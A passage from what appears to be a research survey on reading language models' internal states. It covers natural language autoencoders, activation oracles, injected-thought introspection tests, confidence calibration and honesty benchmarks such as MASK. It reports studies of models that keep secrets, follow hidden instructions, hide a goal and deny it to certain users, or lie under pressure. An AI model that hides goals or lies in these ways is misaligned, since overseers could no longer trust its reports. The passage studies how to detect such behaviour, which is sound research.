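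$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

Every rebuilt state is the same as before, and so is the score, but a human reader would now be wrong about every rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on ordinary meaning. But in early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their scores rose.

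Private codes did appear in a smaller experiment, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which used stories built from templates so that every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser. It depended much less on the false wording but still depended on true claims, as one would expect if the false wording was a code between the original pair.

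Denamganaï ran a similar check on two released NLAs. An outside reconstructor did as well as the original on descriptions from the Qwen NLA but did worse in some tests on descriptions from the Gemma NLA. Codes are therefore a real risk, but they don't seem to be the main problem with the NLAs now in use.

### Whether the descriptions are true

The bigger problem is that the descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The overall rate of false claims hardly changed during training.

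Dingeto tested why reconstruction doesn't correct these errors. Using a released NLA that reads Qwen2.5-7B, he changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the state from the edited text. Only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower limit, because the test also missed most cases in which the state was known to encode the topic. Still, the reconstruction score changed little when he paraphrased the text and fell sharply when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist. Probes also had trouble finding the specific facts, so many of those facts were probably not in the state at that position, and the verbaliser was filling in plausible ones.

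The warm start strongly influences what the descriptions contain. Zhang and Turner examined this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, and Denamganaï reports their figures. An NLA that began with deliberately implausible descriptions reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard NLA. Judges found 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the standard NLA. Descriptions can therefore differ greatly in quality and still support nearly equal reconstruction.

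Denamganaï also tested whether a reader could use a description to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that changed only one or two claims. The reader, another language model, almost always identified the true account when given the conversation itself. Its baseline score came from using a description of some other conversation. With the NLA's description of the right conversation, it closed only 12 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25 per cent for Gemma. Readers did much better when they only had to tell which of several conversations an account belonged to.

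Training can reduce the false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This improved accuracy substantially and did little harm to most other results. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

These checks are possible because we can compare claims about the text with the text itself. The same verbaliser produces claims about what the model was planning, which nobody can check this way. Its descriptions can also omit information that the state contains. In another of Denamganaï's tests, a prompt contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect from the state whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. An omission is therefore only weak evidence that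 the state lacks the information.

### Asking questions about a state

The user of an NLA can't choose what its description covers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a different approach and trained models to answer questions about another model's states. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each state. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

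$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the behavior a hidden instruction required of the model. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the states. The oracle was never trained to rebuild a state, so its training gives no overall measure of what the answers leave out.

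Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on internal states. With models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles' training data included no states from secret-keeping models. These results show that a verbaliser can put unreported content into words. But the models had learned to withhold the secrets, so the tests don't show that a model holds content it is unable to report.

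Oracles also have reporting problems. They rarely express doubt and often answer with little evidence. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model was flattering its user. Its answers were right only 50 per cent of the time, but the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. The cut-off between the two answers was misplaced, so the oracle tended to answer "No" to everything. Villuri and colleagues found the same kind of error in ordinary models.

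Asking repeatedly helps. In one version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, though this left only about a fifth of the cases.

### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may answer correctly from what it already knows, or infer the prompt and answer from that. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with verbalisers that preceded NLAs and Activation Oracles.

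They began with standard test questions, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained to read Llama's states was right 64 per cent of the time. Llama did equally well when given the text of the prompt instead of the states. In the next experiment, one model reconstructed the prompt from the states and another answered from the reconstructed text alone. On most types of question, this method came close to the verbaliser's accuracy. A good result on these questions therefore shows only that the prompt can be recovered from the states, which Nikolaou and colleagues' proof of injectivity would lead us to expect.

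To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues trained Llama, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the verbaliser named a person's favourite board game correctly 42 per cent of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained Llama again, its accuracy fell to 1 per cent. The verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones Llama had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names. With made-up names and made-up attributes, it got nothing right.

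The states did contain some of the information. In a larger version of the made-up data, a linear probe was right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The verbaliser still scored zero, even after the researchers trained it on similar biographies.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had never seen the biographies. Oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Some of the facts must have come from the states, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained them.

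But when asked directly, the fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people, so their reports were far more complete than the oracle's. One reason may be that a model has little need to retrieve someone's favourite food until it is asked about it, and the oracle read states from before any such question.

The same objection is harder to rule out for an NLA, because its verbaliser usually starts with everything the model under study has learned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model explains nearly as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. As a control, an investigator could therefore fine-tune a model on new facts and read its states with a verbaliser that was not trained on them.

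A comparison by Bazzani and Mossing bears more directly on whether models represent more than they report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen saw either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of its own states at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question.

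The descriptions can't contain more information about the author than the text does, but they seem to put it in a form that Qwen can use. This is good evidence that Qwen's states hold relevant information that its direct answers don't reflect, but it isn't conclusive, because the verbaliser had extra training and may have done some of the inference itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so the gap may be specific to weaker models.

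### What a description has to predict

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing a state from its description shows only that the description is enough to identify the state, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarising its plot. They think explanations should have to pass an intervention test, such as whether swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs the model gives.

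Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such tests. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the model's state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and rebuilt a state from each version. They then added the difference between these two states to the model's real state. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. Because the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, it may simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

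A second edit avoided this problem. When Opus's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it usually gave an even number even if a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's state. This made odd answers more common than a random edit did. The changed words did not name a number, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may simply have acted like a new instruction. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

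Taken together, the criticisms suggest that a claim in a description should pass several tests before it counts as evidence about the state:

- It predicts something checkable about the model's later behaviour, and does so better than the same reader could from the text alone.
- It disappears when the verbaliser receives a state from an unrelated prompt, or from a copy of the model that never learned the fact in question.
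- Editing that claim and rebuilding the state changes the model's behaviour in the way the claim implies, while an edit of equal size in another direction does not.

By this standard, the claim "the hint caused this answer" predicts that removing the hint will change the answer. Bazzani and Mossing tested descriptions on predictions of this kind, and none of their improvements to the NLA clearly helped. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

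## Asking the model about its own state

Verbalisers describe a model's internal state from outside. An investigator can also ask the model itself, which takes less work and requires no access to its internal states. But language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so they can convincingly describe a state whether or not they have any access to it.

### What counts as an introspective report

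A model's report about its own state is introspective if it is accurate and was caused by that state. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) argue that the causal link is essential, and that imitating how people talk about their minds is not enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model". The model may have learned this description in training, in which case its accuracy is not evidence that the model inspected its own state.

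One of the two conditions Lindsey adds is that the state must influence the report inside the model, without going through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning aquariums could use its own replies to report a preoccupation with them, but anyone else reading those replies could infer the same thing.

The other condition is that the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose an investigator strengthens the direction for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and the strengthened direction would then supply "love". The swap of Soccer and Rugby in the J-space has the same problem. Lindsey's experiments test this condition only indirectly.

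### Injecting a thought

Lindsey's main experiment asked models whether anything had been added to their states. He built a vector $v$ for a concept such as bread much as Gurnee and colleagues did, from the model's state just before it answered "Tell me about bread". He then added this vector to the state at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" and continued while the model replied. The prompt was the same whether or not Lindsey injected anything, so the model could not infer the answer from the text. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then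 named the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and other Claude models succeeded less often. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials, but some variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests made many. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, succeeded no more often than their false alarm rate would predict. These experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence of how newer models would do.

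A success rate of 20 per cent with no false alarms is hard to attribute to guessing. To check whether an injection makes a model answer yes to anything, Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The models did not answer yes more often. An injection might also push the model to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

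The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use their earlier states to judge what they meant to say. He forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually said it was an accident. When he had injected "bread" into the model's states before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant to say the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the word after the answer did not have a similar effect. The claim was false because Lindsey had chosen the word, but it evidently depended on the model's earlier states.

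### Detecting something without naming it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models, scoring detection and naming separately. The table compares their results with Lindsey's. The ranges show how much the rates varied by injection layer.

| Model | Detected a thought (%) | Detected and named it (%) | False alarms |
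|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9 | 1.3 to 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7 | 0.7 to 12.9 | 0 of 50 |

The Opus figure is for the best strength, while the other figures are averages over several strengths and exclude incoherent replies. So the table does not show which model is best at this task.

Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, pleasant words for concrete things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct names to the injection itself,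 which makes the model more likely to say that word.

Further experiments separated detection from naming. When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, Qwen's naming rate rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Correct names also tended to come later in Qwen's replies than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, correct names came after about 43 words and wrong names after about 12.

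The researchers also stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, it mentioned the concept about as often as before. This is a problem for their account, because those layers include the ones where they trust the detection results most. They reply that an injection can leave effects in the saved states, which might favour the right word without the model recognising it.

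Qwen could often report that a thought was present but not what it was about. This is a different kind of partial report from the ones in Sperling's experiment.

Even the detection results need caution. At many layers, Qwen said yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. After an injection at one of the better settings, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often than this when asked about its own state, so it does seem to detect some injections at this setting, but fewer than the raw rate suggests.

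Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of detection in trials where the models denied detecting an injection. They applied the logit lens to the models' middle layers and found that the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection. The effect faded in the late layers. Injections had the opposite effect on unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result. In a 2026 study, Macar and colleagues found that adding one learned vector to Gemma-3-27B's states increased its reports of detection by about 75 per cent for new concepts, while leaving most of the computation unchanged. Models may therefore detect more injections than they report, because training has made them reluctant to say yes. This would be another misplaced cut-off, like the one Villuri and colleagues found on logic problems.

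### Odd states and odd prompts

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model could pass the injection test without inspecting its own states. The model might use one general ability to notice anything odd, whether a strange prompt or an altered state.

To test this, they added a condition that left the model's states untouched but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When models could answer only that someone had altered their "thoughts" or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B gave results like Claude's, with few false alarms. But they also reported altered thoughts when only the prompt was odd. This is weak evidence against introspection, because the models couldn't answer that the prompt was odd.

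When the researchers added that option, none of the three models could reliably tell an altered state from an odd prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its thoughts had been altered. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had detected almost nothing in the simpler test, reported either kind of change at most 7.7 per cent of the time.

This weakens the case for a special ability to monitor internal states, at least in these models. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey used, so they could not test them. Their result also doesn't show that the original detections were illusory. The prompt on an injection trial is ordinary, so a correct "yes" must still depend on the altered state. But the models failed to report where the oddity came from.

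### Labels from the model's own states

Singh and colleagues also criticise a test that Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Record a model's states as it reads short sentences, some of which describe bad behaviour, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried".
2. Train a probe on these states to recognise the bad behaviour.
3. Use the probe's scores to sort the sentences into two groups, and give each group a label.
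4. Show the model some sentences with their labels, and ask it to label new ones.

The labels come from the model's own states, so Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that the model can monitor those states. But a model could also succeed by noticing that one label goes with bad behaviour.

Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the good and bad labels before training the probe. The probe still found a direction in the model's states, but that direction no longer corresponded to bad behaviour. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

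In another version of the test, the labels came from the main directions along which the states varied. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, before the model had processed them, usually predicted these labels as well as the model did.

They found the same in a 2026 test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. The model has to predict which of three levels its internal support for each answer falls into. Llama 3-70B and Gemma 3-27B were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 to 57 per cent of the time and beat the model in all four comparisons. However, the classifier was trained on 450 examples, while the model had only 30 in its prompt.

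The criticism shows that these tests don't establish introspection, but it doesn't show that models can't introspect, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. The shuffled test is also very demanding, because the model has to report an arbitrary direction that it may never use. A person might be able to report being angry but not the activity of a random set of neurons.

### Comparing self-reports with an observer

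This calls for a control that compares the model's reports with the predictions of an observer who sees the same input. If the observer predicts the state as accurately as the model reports it, the reports are not evidence of privileged access, meaning access to the state that others lack.

Singh and colleagues express the condition as low mutual information between a label and the input, and high mutual information between the label and the internal state. An unaltered model can never literally meet this condition, because its state is a function of the input.

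The condition makes sense if it refers to usable information. A 2025 proposal by Song and colleagues does roughly this, by requiring the model's report to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider at the same or lower computing cost. If $A_{\text{self}}$ is the accuracy of the report and $A_{\text{obs}}$ is the accuracy of the best such observer, then

$$\text{evidence of privileged access} = A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{obs}}$$

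If a model labels its own states correctly 80 per cent of the time and an observer gets 78 per cent right from the text, the model's advantage is only two percentage points. The observer should be as strong as possible and have as many labelled examples as the model. Ashuach and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared probes on one model's states with probes on another's.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. But they had trained the first model to make such predictions. The model might also have predicted its behaviour by working through the task, which requires no record of its own state.

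The injection test passes the control automatically, since an observer who sees only the prompt can't tell which trials had injections. Singh and colleagues think a strong claim of introspection also needs evidence, from inside the model, of a separate process that monitors its other processing. They point out that a model judging whether a film review is positive also reads its own internal states, and nobody calls that introspection. This is a fair point about the word "introspection", but a report can convey what a state contains without a separate monitoring process, so the weaker standard is enough to show that a model can report something.

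### Ratings across a conversation

Injected thoughts are artificial, so it is useful to test reports of states that arise in ordinary conversation. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, did this with 40 everyday conversations between Llama-3.2-3B and a simulated user. After each of ten turns, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

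They compared the ratings with probe readings of the model's internal states from before the question. To build the happiness probe, for example, they took the model's average state when it wrote under a happy system prompt and subtracted its average state under a sad one. "Happiness" here refers only to this direction in the model's states, whether or not the model has feelings.

The visible ratings contained little information. The model used between 1.1 and 3.9 different numbers on average, depending on the question, and its rating for focus was the same in every conversation from the fourth turn on. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated an expected rating from the output scores for the ten digits:

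$$\text{expected rating} = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, P(i)$$

If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the expected rating is 7.4. If the probabilities shift to 0.51 and 0.49, the expected rating rises to 7.49, but the most likely digit is still 7.

The expected ratings tracked the probes, with rank correlations of 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the states had no significant correlation with the ratings. When the researchers pushed the states along a probe's direction, the expected rating moved the same way, so the link is causal.

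The results for other models were uneven. In Llama 8B, the correlations rose to 0.93 for happiness and 0.96 for interest but fell to 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Pushing this model's states along the impulsivity direction also moved its rating the wrong way, so the probe itself may have been poor.

These correlations don't establish privileged access. An increasingly engaging topic could raise both the probe score and the assistant's rating of itself, and an observer reading the transcript might give the same rating. A stronger test would be to have another model rate the assistant from the transcript, then measure how much the assistant's own ratings add to the prediction of the probe score. The pushes along the probe's direction are better evidence, but they may make the assistant rate everything higher. Having it rate a film during the same push would test this.

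The more practical problem for someone who sees only the text is that nearly all of this information is lost when the model outputs a digit.

### Stated and internal confidence

A model's reports of confidence are easier to check than its reports of happiness. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting model, the probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers equally well, but the stated probabilities were too high.

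Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found a much larger difference on factual questions. They trained a probe, using only TriviaQA questions, to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe used the model's state after the model had written its reasoning and before it answered. The table gives the expected calibration error (0 is perfect) for Qwen3-14B.

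| Test | Correct answers (%) | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On TriviaQA, the gap came mostly from how the stated confidence was scaled. Rescaling it with a rule fitted on other TriviaQA questions cut its error to 0.013. But with the same rule, its error averaged 0.274 on the other three tests, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. The probe also ranked answers better than the stated confidence did.

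The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUC for telling them apart was only 0.650. The result is therefore better evidence that the model represents how likely it is to answer a question correctly than that it represents which answer is right.

Xi and colleagues then used the probe to train Qwen to report its confidence more accurately. They had Qwen answer each training question 20 times, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, and discarded examples whose wording no longer matched the number. They then trained the base version of Qwen on the remaining examples. On the three tests outside TriviaQA, the average calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the same kind of examples with the original confidence left the error at 0.522, so most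 of the improvement came from using the probe's scores.

In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, Cacioli (2026) used a similar method on eight models. Their stated confidence averaged between 95 and 99 per cent, so it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. After training, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters separated them 91 to 115 per cent as well as the probe did. At 70 billion parameters, two stages of training closed 66 per cent of the gap between stated confidence and the probe, and only when Cacioli read the confidence from the output scores.

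Training did not fix confident mistakes. Xi and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions on which Qwen chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. The probe still gave these answers an average score of 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was also high.

### Whether training opens a channel or builds one

Training could improve a model's stated confidence in two ways. The model might already have a usable signal of its own uncertainty, which training teaches it to use in its reports. Or training might teach it something new, such as which kinds of question are hard. Only the first would show that the model had represented something it wasn't reporting.

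*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B has a signal of its own uncertainty before any special training. At that stage, the model's stated confidence tracked the uncertainty in its answers better than chance. Training it to decide whether to answer a question or pass it on also improved its stated confidence, though that training never used confidence ratings. This transfer is encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognise hard questions could show it too.

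In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models, each with an added probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The untrained models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy, while the trained probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. This difference overstates the effect of training on the models' reports, because the first figure is based on written numbers and the second on a probe.

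On questions unlike those in training, the predictions mostly followed the consistency of the model's answers. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over $M$ options, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options, including the correct one, 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the trained predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, they correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

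Models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training questions. The simplest explanation is that training let the models report a signal of consistency they already had, and separately taught them where they tend to be wrong. That would also explain why confident mistakes persist.

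Xi and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their probe read the states of the reasoning version of Qwen, while the model they trained was the base version. Training the reasoning version instead gave a similar calibration error of 0.135. The two versions share most of their knowledge, so the base version may have learned to use the same signal in its own states. It may also have learned to estimate difficulty from the questions.

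Two controls would help separate these explanations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained a second copy of its model on the same confidence targets, shuffled among the questions. Any improvement in that copy can't come from the link between a question and its target. This control rules out general effects of training, such as stating lower numbers, but the model trained on the unshuffled targets could still have learned which questions are hard. To test for that, an investigator could train a different model on the same questions and unshuffled targets. If it predicts the first model's accuracy on new questions just as well, the training has probably taught both models about the questions.

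Editing a model's internal state is a more direct test. Cacioli edited trained models' states at the position where they state their confidence, which altered the confidence but left 83 per cent of the answers unchanged. This supports his view that the signal existed before training but wasn't reaching that position, though a mechanism created by training could respond in the same way. The result would be more informative if the same edit also changed the models' stated confidence before training, even slightly.

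The clearest test would be to train a model to report its confidence, then teach it the answers to some obscure questions but not to similar ones, with no further confidence training. If its stated confidence rose only for the questions it had learned to answer, its reports would reflect its own ability to answer. If its confidence stayed the same for both groups, it would have learned only what hard questions look like.

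## Judging honesty when reports are incomplete

A model that makes a false statement may be lying, ignorant, badly calibrated or unable to report what its internal states contain. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has a safety file in its prompt recording that a product failed a fire test, but it tells a customer that the product passed. Before calling this a lie, an evaluator has to find out why the answer differs from the file.

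### Four causes of a false report

There are four main possibilities:

- The model never represented the failure. Nothing in its states separates this product from one that passed.
- A bad cut-off hid it. The model's output scores lean further towards "failed" than they do for other products, but it answers "passed" for all of them.
- The failure is inaccessible. The model's states encode it, and it may even affect other advice the model gives, but no ordinary question brings it out.
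- The model withheld it. It tells an engineer that the product failed, but tells customers otherwise because its instructions are to protect sales.

The table shows what each cause predicts.

| Cause | Probe and margin | A cue or a new answer format | Removing the incentive | Editing the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never represented | Both near chance | No help | No change | No such content to edit |
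| Bad cut-off | Both informative | Worked examples help | No change | Shifting the margin corrects the answer |
| Inaccessible | Only the probe is informative | No help | No change | Other behaviour may change, but not the report |
| Withheld | Probe informative, margin may favour the false answer | May help | The true report appears | Weakening the effect of the incentive brings out the true report |

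Villuri and colleagues used the comparison between the probe and the margin as a diagnostic for logic problems. It can't identify withheld content, because a model under pressure to say "passed" may have output scores that favour "passed" even if it would tell someone else the truth. The evaluator has to ask again without the pressure to find out whether the model would answer differently. A verdict of "inaccessible" is always provisional, since nobody can try every question.

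### Which causes make a report dishonest

Of the four, only withholding can make a report dishonest, and it doesn't always. An assistant that replies "I can't discuss test results" withholds the product's failure without saying anything false, but it lies if it says the product passed.

This fits the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025), which counts a statement as a lie if it differs from what the model believes and the model intends someone to accept it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) leaves out intent because it is so hard to establish, and looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false. By that definition, a model that wrongly believes the product passed and says it failed has told a knowing falsehood, even though its statement is true.

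Someone could argue instead that a report is dishonest whenever a contrary state can be decoded from the model. If a probe decodes "failed" while the model reports "passed", the system had the information and misled the customer, and the customer is no better off if the model couldn't access that information. Training that penalises a model for admitting something might also leave the content in place and remove only the model's ability to report it. An evaluator who excuses inaccessible content would then reward this training by giving a better mark to the model that is less able to report what it represents.

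These reasons justify investigating a decodable state that contradicts the model's statement, and holding the developer responsible for it, but they don't justify calling the statement a lie. A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's behavior, so calling every such contradiction a lie would count models as dishonest over information they never used. Lying and being unable to report also need different remedies, because removing an incentive to lie doesn't give a model the ability to report.

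The definition also has to specify the context in which the model must hold the belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) requires the model to know it is lying in the context where it lies. The paper notes that some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied having this goal, when its instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer. With free users it behaved normally. A probe separated its false denials to enterprise customers from honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 0.997. But at a threshold that gave 2 per cent false alarms, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier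 role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. On the any-context view, the model lies to both groups, while on the stricter view it may lie only to enterprise customers. On either view, an auditor who tested only the free version could miss the goal.

### How MASK establishes a belief

To show that a model contradicted its own belief, an evaluator needs evidence of the belief that doesn't come from the suspect answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds. The conversation may state the fact, as the safety file does. The model may give a different answer when the evaluator removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible. Or the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. The transcript alone is enough to spot the falsehood only in the first case.

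MASK relies mainly on neutral questions. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it. The evaluator also asks about the proposition three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, two further questions check related details. A second language model reads each reply and records which value of the proposition it asserts, if any, and a program compares the values:

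- If the model's neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure contradicts them, it lied.
- If the answers agree, it was honest, even if both are false.
- If it avoided committing itself under pressure, or its neutral answers were inconsistent, the example counts as neither.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, the model has to confirm a falsehood it has already told. In another, the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell a false story, so MASK needs no neutral questions for that kind.

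Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

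A low lie rate doesn't mean a high rate of honest answers. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46 per cent of MASK examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded, refused or shown no stable belief on at least 27 per cent. MASK also counts false statements but not omissions, so a model could improve its score by saying less.

The labels are also imperfect. The automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 hand-labelled examples. The researchers also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its responses matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

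### How incomplete reports mislead the test

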